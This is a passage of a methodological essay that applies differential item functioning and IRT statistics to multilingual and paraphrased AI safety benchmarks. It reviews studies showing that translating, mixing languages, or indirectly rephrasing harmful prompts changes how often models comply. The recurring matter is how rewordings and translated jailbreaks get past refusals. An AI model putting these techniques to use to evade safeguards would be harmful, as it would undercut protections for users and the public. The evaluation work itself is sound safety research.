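IRT-based tests estimate ability and item parameters together. Budgell, Raju and Quartetti (1995), in *Analysis of Differential Item Functioning in Translated Assessment Instruments*, used them on a Canadian government aptitude test and its French translation. They first estimated a and b for every item separately in the English and French groups. Because each analysis sets its own zero point and unit for ability, they then converted the French estimates to the English scale. They repeated the conversion to reduce the influence of items that seemed to show DIF. Finally, they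 compared the two versions of each item using Lord's chi-square, which tests whether both a and b are equal, and area measures, which add up the space between the two curves. Differences in opposite directions cancel in the signed area but not in the unsigned area.

Wallin and Huang describe another common approach, the likelihood-ratio test. The researcher fits one model that holds the item's parameters equal in both groups and another that lets them differ, then checks whether the second model fits the data better by more than chance would explain.

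Budgell and colleagues used two English-speaking and two French-speaking groups of 1,000 people each, so they could compare the languages twice and also compare each language with itself, where any flagged item would be a false alarm. The same-language comparisons flagged nothing on either test. On the 15-item numerical test, Lord's chi-square and Mantel-Haenszel flagged the same five items in both comparisons between languages. This agreement is encouraging for anyone who has too few test-takers for IRT and would have to rely on Mantel-Haenszel.

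The 18-item reasoning test gave less stable results. The unsigned area measure flagged ten items in one round and two in the other, although both rounds drew people at random from the same pool. A tester with a few dozen models should expect at least as much instability, so a single list of flagged probes is provisional.

### Why DIF is relative

Because all these methods compare a probe with other probes, they cannot detect method bias that affects every probe equally. The IRT formula shows why. Suppose that rewriting adds the same amount, c, to the difficulty of every probe in a set. Then b becomes b + c, and the log odds of refusal become:

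a(θ − (b + c)) = a((θ − c) − b)

The right-hand side describes unchanged probes given to models whose ability has fallen by c. Both descriptions predict the same responses, so we cannot tell which is correct from those probes alone, however much data we collect.

Anchor items can settle the question. If the tester knows that one probe behaves alike in both versions, any general shift in the log odds of refusing it must come from a difference in ability. In the 80-model example, the separate set of unrewritten probes serves as the anchor. Every model received those probes in the same form, so the tester could use them to detect the rewritten café probe's extra difficulty.

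Using a faulty item as the anchor can be worse than using no anchor. Wallin and Huang give an example with five items whose log odds in one group differ from those in another by 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8. If a researcher anchors on the fifth item, its difference becomes zero by definition. The other differences become −0.8, −0.8, −0.8 and −0.2, and the group's average ability appears to be 0.8 higher. The three sound items now look faulty and the worst item looks sound, although the predicted responses are exactly the same as before.

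The difference between items stays the same whichever anchor is chosen. For example, the fourth and fifth items are 0.2 apart on both accounts. A tester can therefore establish that a rewrite affected one probe more than another without knowing how much it affected either.

When researchers don't know which items are free of DIF, they often choose anchors using the same responses they use to test for DIF. One procedure starts with all the items, removes those that show DIF, re-estimates the scale from the rest and repeats until the list stops changing. This is circular, because finding DIF requires a common scale and the scale depends on which items are free of DIF. Researchers get around this by assuming that most items are. In the five-item example this works, because the median of the five differences is zero. If the rewrite had shifted three of the five items, the method could fail.

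Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem with harmful prompts in ten languages in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*. Few prompts behaved alike in every language, so repeatedly removing items left them with no anchors. Instead, they used Lord's chi-square to compare English with each of the other languages and kept the 40 prompts that differed least on average. They then checked the choice with Mantel-Haenszel and logistic regression. The anchors showed less DIF than the other candidates, but logistic regression still flagged the average anchor for non-uniform DIF in three of the nine non-English languages, compared with 5.6 for the average remaining candidate.

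Zhang and colleagues also simulated responses so that they knew which prompts had DIF. When half the prompts had DIF, and equal numbers had become easier and harder, only 4% of the anchors that their method chose had DIF. When all the prompts with DIF had shifted in the same direction, 60% of the chosen anchors had DIF, which is worse than choosing at random. Rewriting could easily produce such a one-sided shift. For example, disguising the harmful intent of every request will probably make most of them harder to refuse.

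In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) chose as anchors the quarter of test questions whose difficulty ranking changed least between languages. This is a sensible way to find questions that stand out, but a ranking can't show whether all the questions became harder or easier by the same amount.

When probes are paraphrased, a tester can avoid circular reasoning by leaving some of them unchanged. This doesn't work for translation, because a probe left in English doesn't test the model in the other language. The tester needs evidence beyond the responses to the probes, such as bilingual readers' judgements of whether the harm is equally obvious in both versions, or a check that the models understand the translated requests.

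### What changes when the test-takers are models

In the 80-model example, each model received only one of the two versions. If each model instead receives both, in separate conversations, the tester can compare it with itself and no longer needs ability bands to make the comparison fair.

The standard test for such paired yes-or-no data is McNemar's test. Suppose 40 models take both versions of the café probe, and 28 refuse the original while 20 refuse the rewrite, the same overall percentages as in the 80-model example.

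| | Refused the rewrite | Complied with the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Refused the original | 18 | 10 |
| Complied with the original | 2 | 10 |

McNemar's test uses only the 12 models that changed, because the 28 that did the same thing both times don't show which version is harder. If the versions were equally hard, about six models would have changed in each direction, but ten complied only with the rewrite and two only with the original. The chi-square is (|10 − 2| − 1)² / 12, or about 4.1, which is significant at the 5% level. This is a clearer result than before, with half as many models.

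The gain depends on models behaving consistently across versions. If their answers to the two versions were unrelated, the same totals would typically come from 14 models changing in one direction and six in the other, giving a chi-square of only 2.45.

McNemar's test compares totals, so it can also miss changes in which models refuse. If ten models refuse only the English version and ten others refuse only the Spanish one, the totals are equal and the test finds no difference, although half of the 40 models have switched. It would also find no difference for the invented Spanish café probe, which models A and B resisted and C and D did not. A tester checking whether two versions expose the same weakness therefore has to report both how many models changed and which direction was more common. A paired test also can't separate a fault in one probe from a general effect of the new language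 or format. To separate them, the tester has to compare the change in that probe with the changes in the other probes.

Some of the switching will be noise, because a model may refuse a request once and grant it the next time. A model that refuses a probe 70% of the time will give different verdicts in 42% of pairs of attempts, even with identical wording. Running the original probe twice and counting the changes provides a control, as Budgell and colleagues did by comparing English speakers with English speakers. Only changes beyond that number are evidence that the rewrite affects the verdict.

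Running each prompt several times reduces noise. Zhang and colleagues sent every prompt to every model ten times, a number they chose after simulating models that differed on a single underlying trait. The strongest pattern in the responses accounted for 24% of the variance with one run per prompt and 73% with ten. Repeated runs do not increase the number of models tested, so it is safer to calculate each model's refusal rate on both versions and treat the difference as one observation.

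The shortage of models is harder to fix. The International Test Commission advises at least 200 test-takers per version for DIF studies and 500 for IRT. Zhang and colleagues had 61 configurations, which they made by running only 16 base models at up to four randomness settings each. Two settings of the same model differed in estimated ability by 0.044 on average, while two different models with almost the same overall failure rate differed by 0.465. For questions about models in general, the sample was therefore closer to 16 than to 61. Refitting their statistical model to the 16 base models alone gave nearly the same ability ranking, so the extra settings did not distort the results but added little.

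Related models can make the result of a paired test look more certain than it is. If six of the ten models that refused only the original café probe were variants of a single model, the tester would have about five independent cases against two, and McNemar's chi-square would fall from 4.1 to about 0.6.

Mantel-Haenszel also has problems with small samples, because it needs models at every ability level for each version. In Zhang and colleagues' data, large differences between languages left some levels sparse or empty, and the method gave no result for about 32% of prompt-language combinations.

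AI models change more suddenly than populations of students do. The Stanford AIMS Lab warns that item response theory (IRT) parameters no longer apply after a developer fine-tunes a model or changes its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation. Even if two versions of a probe behaved alike on last year's models, testers need to compare them again on this year's.

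### Why a non-significant difference does not prove equivalence

Finding no significant difference does not show that two versions are interchangeable. In the 80-model example, the corrected test was not significant, but the data are compatible with odds ratios from about 1 to nearly 9, so declaring the versions interchangeable would be a serious error. Smaller studies are less likely to detect a real difference, so treating a non-significant result as proof of equivalence rewards testers for collecting too little data.

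Equivalence testing puts the burden of proof on the claim that the two versions behave alike. Before seeing the results, the tester sets a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. The test assumes that the true difference is larger than the margin unless the data rule this out in both directions. At the 5% level, this is the same as requiring the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie inside the margin.

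Suppose two versions of a probe count as equivalent if their refusal rates differ by less than ten percentage points. Forty models take both versions. 28 refuse the original and 27 refuse the rewrite, including four that refuse only the original and three that refuse only the rewrite. The refusal rates differ by only 2.5 points, and McNemar's test finds no significant difference. But the 90% interval for the change in refusal rate runs from a fall of about 13 points to a rise of about 8, so the tester has not shown equivalence. With 200 independent models and the same proportions, the interval would run from a fall of about 7 points to a rise of about 2, which is within the margin and would show equivalence.

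Few testers have 200 independent models, but repeated runs can help. If each of the 40 models took each version 20 times, the difference between a model's two refusal rates might have a standard deviation of about 15 points across models, instead of about 42 with single runs. If the average refusal rate then fell by 2.5 points, the interval would run from a 1.5-point rise to a 6.5-point fall, which is inside the margin.

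The choice of margin depends on how the tester will use the result. A company that requires a refusal rate of 95% can't accept a margin of ten points, because a model could pass on one version and fall well short on the other. For DIF, testers could borrow the ETS threshold of 1.0 on the delta scale, which corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.5. But thresholds from school tests may not suit AI models. When Zhang and colleagues applied the ETS scheme to each prompt's worst result, nearly all the prompts fell into the category for the largest effects.

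The margin can apply to one probe or to a whole set, and the results may differ. Wallin and Huang note that DIF in opposite directions can cancel in a total score, while small shifts in the same direction add up. If one rewritten probe lowers the refusal rate by 15 points and another raises it by 15, their combined rate is unchanged, so the pair could pass an equivalence test that neither would pass alone. That may be acceptable for a benchmark that always uses both probes and reports only the total, but a tester who reuses one of them in another test would carry over its 15-point shift.

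## MultiJail: the same harmful prompts in ten languages

If a model refuses a harmful prompt in English but complies with it in Swahili, the model may be less safe in Swahili, or the translator may have changed the request. Zhang and colleagues used IRT to separate these explanations. They sent 315 harmful prompts, each in ten languages, ten times to each of 61 configurations of 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, collecting 1.9 million responses. Most of the models were cheaper, faster versions such as GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, so the results may not hold for the developers' largest models.

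### Where the prompts came from

The prompts come from MultiJail, a benchmark that Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*. The researchers took 15 English prompts from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and 300 from transcripts of Anthropic's red teaming. Native speakers translated them into three languages with a lot of text on the web (Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese), three with less (Arabic, Korean and Thai) and three with very little (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese). Other native speakers checked a sample of the translations, with a target pass rate of over 97%.

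In the 2023 results, GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to 0.95% of the English prompts and 5.96% of the prompts in the other nine languages. ChatGPT did so for 0.63% of the English prompts and 10.19% of the others, and its rate in Bengali was 28.25%. Deng and colleagues attributed the difference to safety training that had concentrated on English.

When Google's translations replaced the human ones, ChatGPT's average rate outside English rose only slightly, to 11.15%. This is reassuring about the average, but differences on individual prompts could have cancelled out.

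### Splitting a failure into its parts

Zhang and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.2, judge whether each response was safe. They then modelled the probability of a safe response as:

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

Here σ is the S-shaped IRT curve. The values in the table are invented, for one model and one prompt translated into Swahili.

| Term | What it stands for | Example |
|---|---|---|
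| θ | The model's refusal ability in English | 1.5 |
| δ | How much the model's ability shifts in Swahili | −0.3 |
| β | How hard the prompt is to refuse in English | 0.2 |
| γ | How much harder Swahili makes prompts in general | 0.2 |
| τ | The extra difficulty of this prompt in Swahili | 0.8 |
| α | The prompt's discrimination | 2 |

In English, δ, γ and τ are zero by definition, so the formula gives 2 × (1.5 − 0.2) = 2.6, or a 93% chance of a safe response. In Swahili it gives 2 × (1.2 − 1.2) = 0, or 50%. If τ were zero, the chance in Swahili would be 83%, so most of the fall comes from this particular prompt rather than the model's general weakness in Swahili. The study uses τ, the prompt-by-language gap, to measure DIF.

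The equation gives each model a single ability for all kinds of harm. To test this assumption, Zhang and colleagues ran a factor analysis on the responses. The strongest pattern accounted for 7.37 times as much variance as the next, well above their required ratio of three. Models that refused one kind of harmful request generally refused the others too. On a second benchmark, XSafety, the ratio was only 3.31, which they call borderline. Other researchers dispute whether refusal is a single trait. With only 16 underlying models, the pattern may largely reflect how strict each developer is.

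Anchors make it possible to divide the extra difficulty in the equation between a language (γ) and its prompts (τ). Before choosing the 40 anchors with Lord's chi-square, Zhang and colleagues discarded prompts that drew safe responses less than 5% or more than 95% of the time, because these carry little information. They then used a tight prior, an assumption made before seeing the data, to keep τ close to zero for the anchors rather than exactly zero.

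This way of choosing anchors is a heuristic. In one simulation, half the prompts had DIF, with a mix of easier and harder prompts like the one estimated from the real data. About 27% of the chosen anchors had DIF, which is better than the 50% expected from choosing at random, but the scale still depends partly on prompts with DIF.

The anchors also can't separate γ from δ, because both affect every Swahili prompt, including the anchors. The priors determine how much of the effect is attributed to Swahili being a hard language and how much to all the models being weak in it, so neither number is very informative alone.

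For the other 275 prompts, Zhang and colleagues used a "horseshoe" prior, which pulls most gaps towards zero but lets a few stay large if the responses strongly support them. If every Swahili prompt were 0.2 harder than its English original, the horseshoe would favour one language effect of 0.2 over hundreds of separate gaps of that size. The prior makes unusual prompts stand out, but it builds in the assumption that most prompts behave much the same after translation.

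The results fit that assumption poorly. The median size of τ was 0.46 and the average discrimination was 2.72. For an average prompt, a gap of 0.46 changes the log odds of a safe response by about 1.25, an odds ratio of 3.5. ETS's threshold for a large effect in a school test corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.9. By that standard, a typical MultiJail prompt does not behave like its English original once translated.

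The equation gives each prompt the same discrimination in every language, so it cannot represent non-uniform DIF. Dhar and colleagues estimated difficulty and discrimination separately for 250 maths problems in 11 languages. On a scale where 1 means that every language ranks the problems identically, agreement was 0.53 for difficulty but only 0.19 for discrimination. If discrimination also varies across languages for harmful prompts, some of the extra difficulty in Zhang and colleagues' results may be a change in how sharply a prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

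### Models that fail most often in English

English had the highest overall failure rate of the ten languages, although the 2023 results suggested it would be the safest. It was the worst language for 22 of the 61 configurations: all 16 of xAI's Grok, all four of DeepSeek's and two of the five from Anthropic. The proportion is similar when each base model is counted once, at six of 16. GPT models often failed most in Swahili or Javanese.

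Grok had the largest reversal. Its configurations gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of English prompts and 12.3% of Bengali ones. The rates were 35.4% and 18.8% in the versions that do not reason before answering.

A model may look safer in Bengali because it did not understand the request. Zhang and colleagues checked this for Grok by having GPT-4.1 mini look for signs of incomprehension, such as a request for a translation. It found them in about 2.2% of the answers in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. Removing these answers raised Grok's failure rate in Javanese from 15.4% to 16.1%, still well below the 22.3% in English. But the check counted any response that engaged with the content as genuine, so it would miss a model that misread a request and answered a harmless version of it. The researchers found better evidence that the difference is real by reading 300 prompts and responses from the models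 that failed most in English. The English answers complied in detail, while the answers in languages with little web text were short refusals.

Alternatively, translation may have made the requests less harmful. Zhang and colleagues argue that a fault in the prompts should affect all models, so it cannot easily explain why Grok and GPT moved in opposite directions. The argument has some merit, but the same fault can have different effects. A vaguer request might draw a less harmful answer from a model that would have complied anyway, while a stricter model might no longer notice the harm and start to comply.

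The researchers repeated the study with a sample of 3,080 prompts from XSafety, which shares four languages with MultiJail. English was again the worst language for 22 configurations, this time out of 53, but eight Grok configurations had dropped off the list and eight GPT configurations had joined it. Each model received each prompt only once, so some of the changes may be noise. The result supports the claim that some models fail most in English, but it doesn't show that a benchmark can reliably identify which ones.

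XSafety helps to rule out one explanation. If prompts work best in the language they were written in, English-authored prompts would be most dangerous in English. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2023), who created XSafety, report in *All Languages Matter* that they took 13 of its 14 categories from a Chinese benchmark, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as also English-authored. They translated the prompts with Google Translate and had professionals proofread them twice. Most of XSafety's English prompts are therefore translations, which makes the failures in English harder to attribute to English authorship. All four models that Wang and colleagues tested in 2023 were safest in English, as in Deng and colleagues' study.

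Korean shows a similar reversal. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) found that requests about weapons, crime and political violence consistently drew less harmful output in Korean than in English. Many of the requests used jailbreaks such as role-play, so the researchers also tested the requests without them. Closed models then produced only slightly less harmful output in Korean than in English, and open-source models produced more. Part of the apparent safety in Korean therefore came from jailbreaks working less well in that language.

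Deng and colleagues had seen a related effect with ChatGPT. When they put a popular English jailbreak in front of the translated prompts, 80.92% of the answers were unsafe. When they translated the jailbreak as well, the rate fell to 58.66%, and it fell furthest in the languages with the least web text. They suspected that ChatGPT did not fully understand the translated instructions. A translated jailbreak can therefore test both whether a model can follow an elaborate instruction and whether it will refuse a harmful request. Most MultiJail prompts are plain requests, so this is less of a problem for Zhang and colleagues' results.

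The older pattern still appears in *Minionese*, a jailbreak benchmark in 18 languages, which includes prompts that models reliably refuse in English but grant in other languages. This is compatible with the reversal, because a model can grant some requests only in English and others only in Bengali. A test limited to prompts that the model refuses in English would reveal only the second kind of failure.

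### Which prompts change in translation

Zhang and colleagues found that 44% of the non-anchor prompts were harder in Javanese than in English, even after allowing for the general effect of the language. The share was 34% in Swahili and between 17% and 27% in the other seven languages.

These percentages are hard to compare across languages because the threshold varies. A prompt counts if τ is larger than the size of the language's general effect, γ. Swahili has the second-highest share but ranks sixth of the nine languages in average gap size, while Korean ranks second in average gap size and has a much lower share.

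Translation quality explained little of the variation in the gaps. Zhang and colleagues scored the translations with four automated measures and found that better translations had slightly smaller gaps, but the correlation was about −0.10, which accounts for about 1% of the variation. Native speakers also rated 945 translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali, and their ratings had almost no correlation with the gaps (−0.01).

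Mistranslation can still matter despite the weak correlation across all the prompts. The native speakers rated 40 of the 945 translations as poor or unintelligible and found noticeable problems in another 66. Because most translations were good, differences in quality could explain little of the overall variation. But six of the 50 largest gaps in the three languages involved a poor translation, compared with about two expected by chance. The automated measures were also noisy. Their average correlation with the native speakers' ratings was 0.29 in Bengali and 0.09 in Chinese.

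In the Bengali version of one prompt, a question about how to hot-wire a car without setting off the alarm became one about how to warm a car. That version's τ of 8.2 is among the largest in the study. In another prompt, a question about selling drugs to children became one about selling them medicine.

Such errors should make a request less harmful, yet a positive τ means that models gave more unsafe answers than expected. Only 43% of the responses to the Bengali "warm a car" prompt counted as safe. Some models may have guessed what the user meant and explained how to start the car. The judge may also have marked harmless answers as unsafe. In either case, the high failure rate does not show that models are unusually willing to help someone steal a car when asked in Bengali.

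Large gaps also occurred where the translation was perfect. Native speakers examined 30 such prompts and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. A request for a named American's Social Security number, for example, refers to something with no direct equivalent in some countries. In five of the 12, the speaker felt that the prompt had become less threatening, less specific, or more formal or casual.

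Zhang and colleagues present this only as a plausible contributing factor. They report no similar review of well-translated prompts with small gaps, and many MultiJail prompts mention American people, places and institutions, so the same reviewers might have found mismatches in 12 of any 30 prompts. The reviewers also knew they were looking for an explanation, which could have made them more likely to find one. The other 18 prompts remain unexplained, like most of the items that Gierl and colleagues' translators reviewed in the Canadian exams.

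Some of the prompts are not clearly harmful even in the original English. One asks how to prevent criminals from using the user's credit card details. GPT-5.2 classed the English wording of 45 of the 315 prompts as harmless or open to a harmless reading. This ambiguity did not predict the size of the gaps, but it lets a model improve its MultiJail score by refusing reasonable questions.

Judging errors seem to explain little of the overall pattern. Three AI judges assessed the same 9,450 responses, and the correlation between their disagreement and the size of the gap was only 0.10. But for the 100 largest gaps, the judges disagreed on 17.7% of responses, against 9.8% for the rest, so the verdicts are least reliable for the prompts a tester would most want to investigate. The comparison also can't detect a bias that all three judges share. Two of the researchers checked 300 of GPT-5.2's verdicts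 and agreed with 93% and 97% of them, but the sample included only 30 responses per language, and for most languages they relied on Google Translate.

### English as the point of comparison

The hot-wire prompt has a large gap in at least eight of the nine languages. Mistranslation can't be the whole explanation, because the gap is 7.9 in Thai, where the native speaker did not rate the translation as poor.

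The English version of a prompt may be the unusual one. Suppose a prompt has a difficulty of 1 in English and 3 in both Thai and Korean, and language has no general effect on difficulty. With English as the reference, the prompt has a gap of 2 in both Thai and Korean. With Thai as the reference, it has no gap in Korean and a gap of −2 in English. Changing the reference from English to Thai therefore makes the English version look unusual instead of the two translations, even though the responses are the same.

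Models may have learned from English safety training that "hot-wire" signals theft, but may not recognise the same request in other languages. That would be a real weakness in those languages even if every translation were perfect, and it would explain why a prompt can deviate in languages as different as Italian and Swahili. Zhang and colleagues found that the strongest pattern in the gaps affected all nine languages in a similar way. Much of each language's gap in the equation is therefore a difference between English and the other languages in general.

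The researchers tested how much the choice of English as the reference language mattered by refitting the equation with each of the other nine languages in its place. English remained the worst language for 19 to 22 configurations, and the ranking of models by ability was fairly stable, with an average correlation of 0.88. The list of the 100 largest gaps was much less stable. Its average Jaccard overlap, the number of entries on both lists divided by the number on at least one, was 0.38. Two lists with that overlap share about 55 entries, far more than chance would produce, and some change is unavoidable because the reference language can't have gaps of its own. But a tester using such a list to choose which translations to repair would pick many different ones depending on the reference language.

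Repeated entries for one prompt can also distort conclusions about types of harm. Zhang and colleagues report that large gaps cluster in physical harms, with theft at the top. Theft accounts for 18 of the 100 largest gaps, with an average of 4.02, while discrimination averages 2.17. But at least eight of the 18 are the hot-wire prompt in different languages, and without them the theft average falls to about 2.1. The evidence that theft prompts produce large gaps therefore comes largely from one prompt. Weapons, with 16 entries and an average of 2.70, are a better example of the pattern.

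### Predicting responses in another language

Zhang and colleagues also left out all the responses in one language, fitted the equation to the other nine and predicted the missing responses. They measured success with the AUC, the chance that the equation gives a randomly chosen safe response a higher probability of being safe than a randomly chosen unsafe one. The average AUC was 0.875, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

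This shows that models that are weak in nine languages tend to be weak in the tenth, and that prompts that are hard in nine tend to be hard in the tenth too. Both patterns are strong enough to be useful to anyone who wants to translate a benchmark.

It does not support the estimates of τ, however. The equation has no information about a prompt's gap in a language missing from its data, and the version without τ also scored 0.875. The simpler methods were also easier to beat than they appear, because several need failure rates from the missing language and so could do no better than chance. The best of the others used each model's average failure rate and scored 0.701. Zhang and colleagues did not test the obvious alternative of predicting from each prompt's average failure rate in the other nine languages.

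Better evidence for τ comes from a test that left out a random fifth of the data, where including τ raised the AUC from 0.887 to 0.939. Part of this gain may come from duplicates, since the equation could be fitted to Grok at one randomness setting and tested on Grok at another. But τ also raised the average AUC from 0.807 to 0.834 when the researchers left out all of one developer's models, so at least some of the gaps recur in models from different companies. A simple table of how often the other developers' models failed each prompt in each language did better still, at 0.863. The equation's advantage here is that it offers an explanation of the failures.

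### Adapted and natively written prompts

MultiJail can only test for harms that its English-speaking authors thought of, however accurate its translations. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) makes this point about translated benchmarks in general. Instead of translating prompts, it uses 25 types of harm for each country, based on local institutions, platforms and laws. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, a review of 37 benchmarks, found that relying on translated English prompts was a recurring pattern. Van de Vijver and Tanzer described this problem as construct bias, where a test can work equally well in two languages and still omit much of what matters in one of them.

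To fill the gap, Ning, Gu and colleagues (2025) collected 45,000 entries in 12 languages, including Hungarian and Malay, for LinguaSafe. Some entries are translated from English, some are translated and adapted to the local culture, and others come from online forums and social media in the language itself. For the adapted prompts, a language model drafted, assessed and revised each translation, and people then corrected it. In samples of 500, errors fell from 71% to 12% in Bengali and from 36% to 3% in Malay.

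The instructions allowed the reviewers correcting the adaptations to make a prompt more harmful than the original, but not less. This rule prevents errors like the "warm a car" translation. But if reviewers often made prompts more harmful, the non-English prompts would be more harmful as a group than the English ones. Comparisons among the non-English prompts would not reveal this shift, because it would look like a general weakness of the models in those languages.

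LinguaSafe's vulnerability scores vary widely between languages. The score, on which lower is safer, combines two tasks, recognising unsafe prompts in a multiple-choice question and responding to them directly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14.0 in English, 5.9 in Thai and 28.3 in Hungarian. English was the safest language for only four of the nine models. But each language has different native prompts, so we can't tell from these scores whether Claude is less safe in Hungarian or had a harder test. Ning and colleagues also don't report separate results for the translated, adapted and native prompts, so we can't check whether the models rank the same way on all three.

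Lee and colleagues' Korean study used a more informative design, which let them measure the effect of language separately from that of setting. They made four versions of each of 670 prompts that mention particular places or institutions: an American scenario in English, the same scenario in Korean, a Korean scenario in English, and a Korean scenario in Korean. In one Korean scenario, the Anheung Test Site replaced Groom Lake, an American military site. Depending on the model, moving the scenario to Korea either strengthened or weakened the effect of the Korean language, which translation alone would not have shown.

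Some jailbreaks disguise the text, for example by writing it backwards. For these, translators restored the original text, translated it into Korean and applied the same disguise to the translation.

The direction of the effect still depends on how researchers adapt the prompts, and "culturally adapted" can evidently describe quite different tests. Lee and colleagues note that another project, CAGE, found that culturally adapted Korean prompts succeeded more often than direct translations. CAGE used prompts written by a language model and covered a broader range of harms, while Lee and colleagues had people replace American references with Korean ones and keep the rest of the scenario.

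Zhang and colleagues call for a benchmark of natively written prompts with matching versions in other languages, and say no existing benchmark fully meets their criteria. XSafety comes closer than they recognised, because its source is mostly Chinese. But its creators removed the prompts tied to Chinese culture before translating the rest, so it leaves out the cases that would show what translation into English loses.

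## Harmful and harmless prompts in several wordings

Paraphrasing a request avoids many of the problems of translation, because the names, laws and institutions in it stay the same. It should therefore be a simpler way to test whether a model responds to what a user wants or to how the user words it. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, by Zhou, Yao and colleagues, is a careful attempt at such a test and shows that this kind of test still needs many checks.

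### One request in five forms

The researchers took 370 harmful requests involving physical harm, cyber abuse, fraud and violent wrongdoing from two public benchmarks, HarmBench and AdvBench. They used five forms of each request: the original, an English paraphrase made by translating the original into a distant language and back, a Chinese translation, an English sentence with Chinese noun phrases, and an indirect version that turned the request into a roundabout or hypothetical question. They gave all 1,850 prompts to each of five models at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely next word. This removes most of the randomness from its answers.

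The researchers prepared every rewording in advance. Some earlier studies asked the model under test to translate or rephrase the request before answering it, so a model that translated badly could look safe. A separate safety-trained model may refuse to paraphrase the most harmful requests, or may tone them down. Machine translation and programs that swap noun phrases don't refuse requests. Only the indirect version needed a language model, and the researchers used DeepSeek-V3, which was also one of the five models they tested.

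Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether each response gave usable help with the original harmful request. None of the five tested models came from the judge's developer. A human annotator labelled 185 responses without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the two sets of labels agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.86, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

The same judge compared each rewording with its original and found the intent preserved in 94.1% of the mixed versions, 93.8% of the Chinese translations and 91.9% of the paraphrases. The figure was only 82.4% for the indirect versions, some of which had softened a request into an abstract question. The human annotator did not check intent, so these percentages depend on one model's judgments.

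The researchers then used McNemar's test to compare each rewording with the original for each model, for a total of 20 comparisons. Six were significant after correction for the number of tests, and in five of these the rewording made the model safer. In the sixth, GPT-4o-mini in Chinese, the verdict changed from safe to unsafe for 24 requests and from unsafe to safe for two. The other 14 results are inconclusive because only 26 requests changed verdict in a typical comparison. With so few changes, the test could reliably detect only a lopsided split, such as 20 in one direction and 6 in the other.

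The table shows the percentage of requests that drew an unsafe answer.

| Model | Original | Average of the five forms | Worst single form | At least one of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6 | 8.8 | 13.5 | 16.8 |
| GPT-4o | 5.4 | 5.8 | 7.0 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1 | 13.9 | 15.1 | 20.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9 | 10.2 | 14.9 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9 | 15.7 | 20.0 | 25.1 |

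The last column is higher than the others because different requests failed in different forms. Depending on the model, 5.4% to 13.0% of requests got a safe response in the original wording but an unsafe one in at least one other. The share of requests that failed in at least one form was 3.3 to 12.9 percentage points higher than the failure rate for the worst single form.

### What the combined count shows

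The combined count, which is the number of requests that fail in at least one wording, can never be smaller than the count for the worst single wording. If a model fails the same ten requests in two wordings, the combined count is ten. If one of the ten failures in the second wording is on a different request, the combined count is eleven. Zhou and colleagues report that the 95% confidence interval for the gap between the combined rate and the worst single wording's rate excludes zero for all five models. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they calculated the interval by repeatedly resampling the 370 requests, and the gap in any such sample is either zero or positive. About four requests that fail only in other wordings are enough to keep the interval above zero.

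The researchers conclude that testing with the original wording overestimates safety. That is true if the tester is concerned with an attacker who can try several wordings, although a count of successes across all wordings will keep rising as more are added. But the original wording does not overestimate safety compared with the average wording. For three of the five models, it drew more unsafe answers than the average of the five forms, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro no other form drew more.

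On average, one form reveals 53% of the failures that all five reveal, and three forms reveal about 85%. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the five forms are not a sample from all the ways of making a request, so these figures describe only this set of wordings, and three paraphrases may not be enough for another benchmark.

Random variation could also make the combined count exceed the count for the worst single form, because a model that fails slightly different requests on each run would accumulate failures over five runs even if the wording never changed. To rule this out, the researchers sent the original wording five times to GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. The text of DeepSeek's answers varied in 98% of the repeats, but the safety verdict never changed, and neither model had new failures on any of the 370 requests. Rewording had produced new failures on about 34 requests for GPT-4o-mini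 and 23 for DeepSeek-V3.

This is the best evidence in the study that wording matters, but it covers only two models and leaves out Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the largest gap. It also covers only the original wording. A model might never grant a request in the original English but grant the Chinese version one time in five. The translation has made that model less safe, but a single run has only a one-in-five chance of showing it, and a second run of the study might find a different set of failures. Repeating every version of each prompt would show how much the number of failures depends on chance.

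The repeats also can't reveal judging errors that affect one form more than another. The human check is reassuring here, since agreement with the judge was only somewhat lower for Chinese responses (0.82) than for English ones (0.92).

Three of the four rewordings came from the same machine-translation system, and two of them put some or all of the request into Chinese. If the system mistranslates a noun, the error can appear in both the Chinese and the mixed version, so the two versions are not independent tests of the request. The indirect version, which does not rely on translation, on its own added new failures on 4.1% of requests for GPT-4o-mini, 4.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.1% for DeepSeek-V3. The translation system therefore does not explain the whole effect, but the study provides little evidence about slang, misspellings or a change from formal to casual English.

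Some rewordings also changed how the models compared with one another. In the English paraphrase, the two GPT models still had much lower failure rates than the other three, but this pattern didn't hold in the mixed version. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost the same failure rate in the original wording, but in the mixed version Flash stayed at 15.1% and Pro fell to 6.5%. In the indirect version, DeepSeek-V3's rate fell from 18.9% to 6.8%, which moved it from the least safe of the five models to the second safest, while GPT-4o-mini's rate rose slightly. Softened requests may explain part of DeepSeek's fall. DeepSeek also wrote the indirect versions, and the study can't show whether a model responds differently to its own text.

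### Refusals that vary between runs

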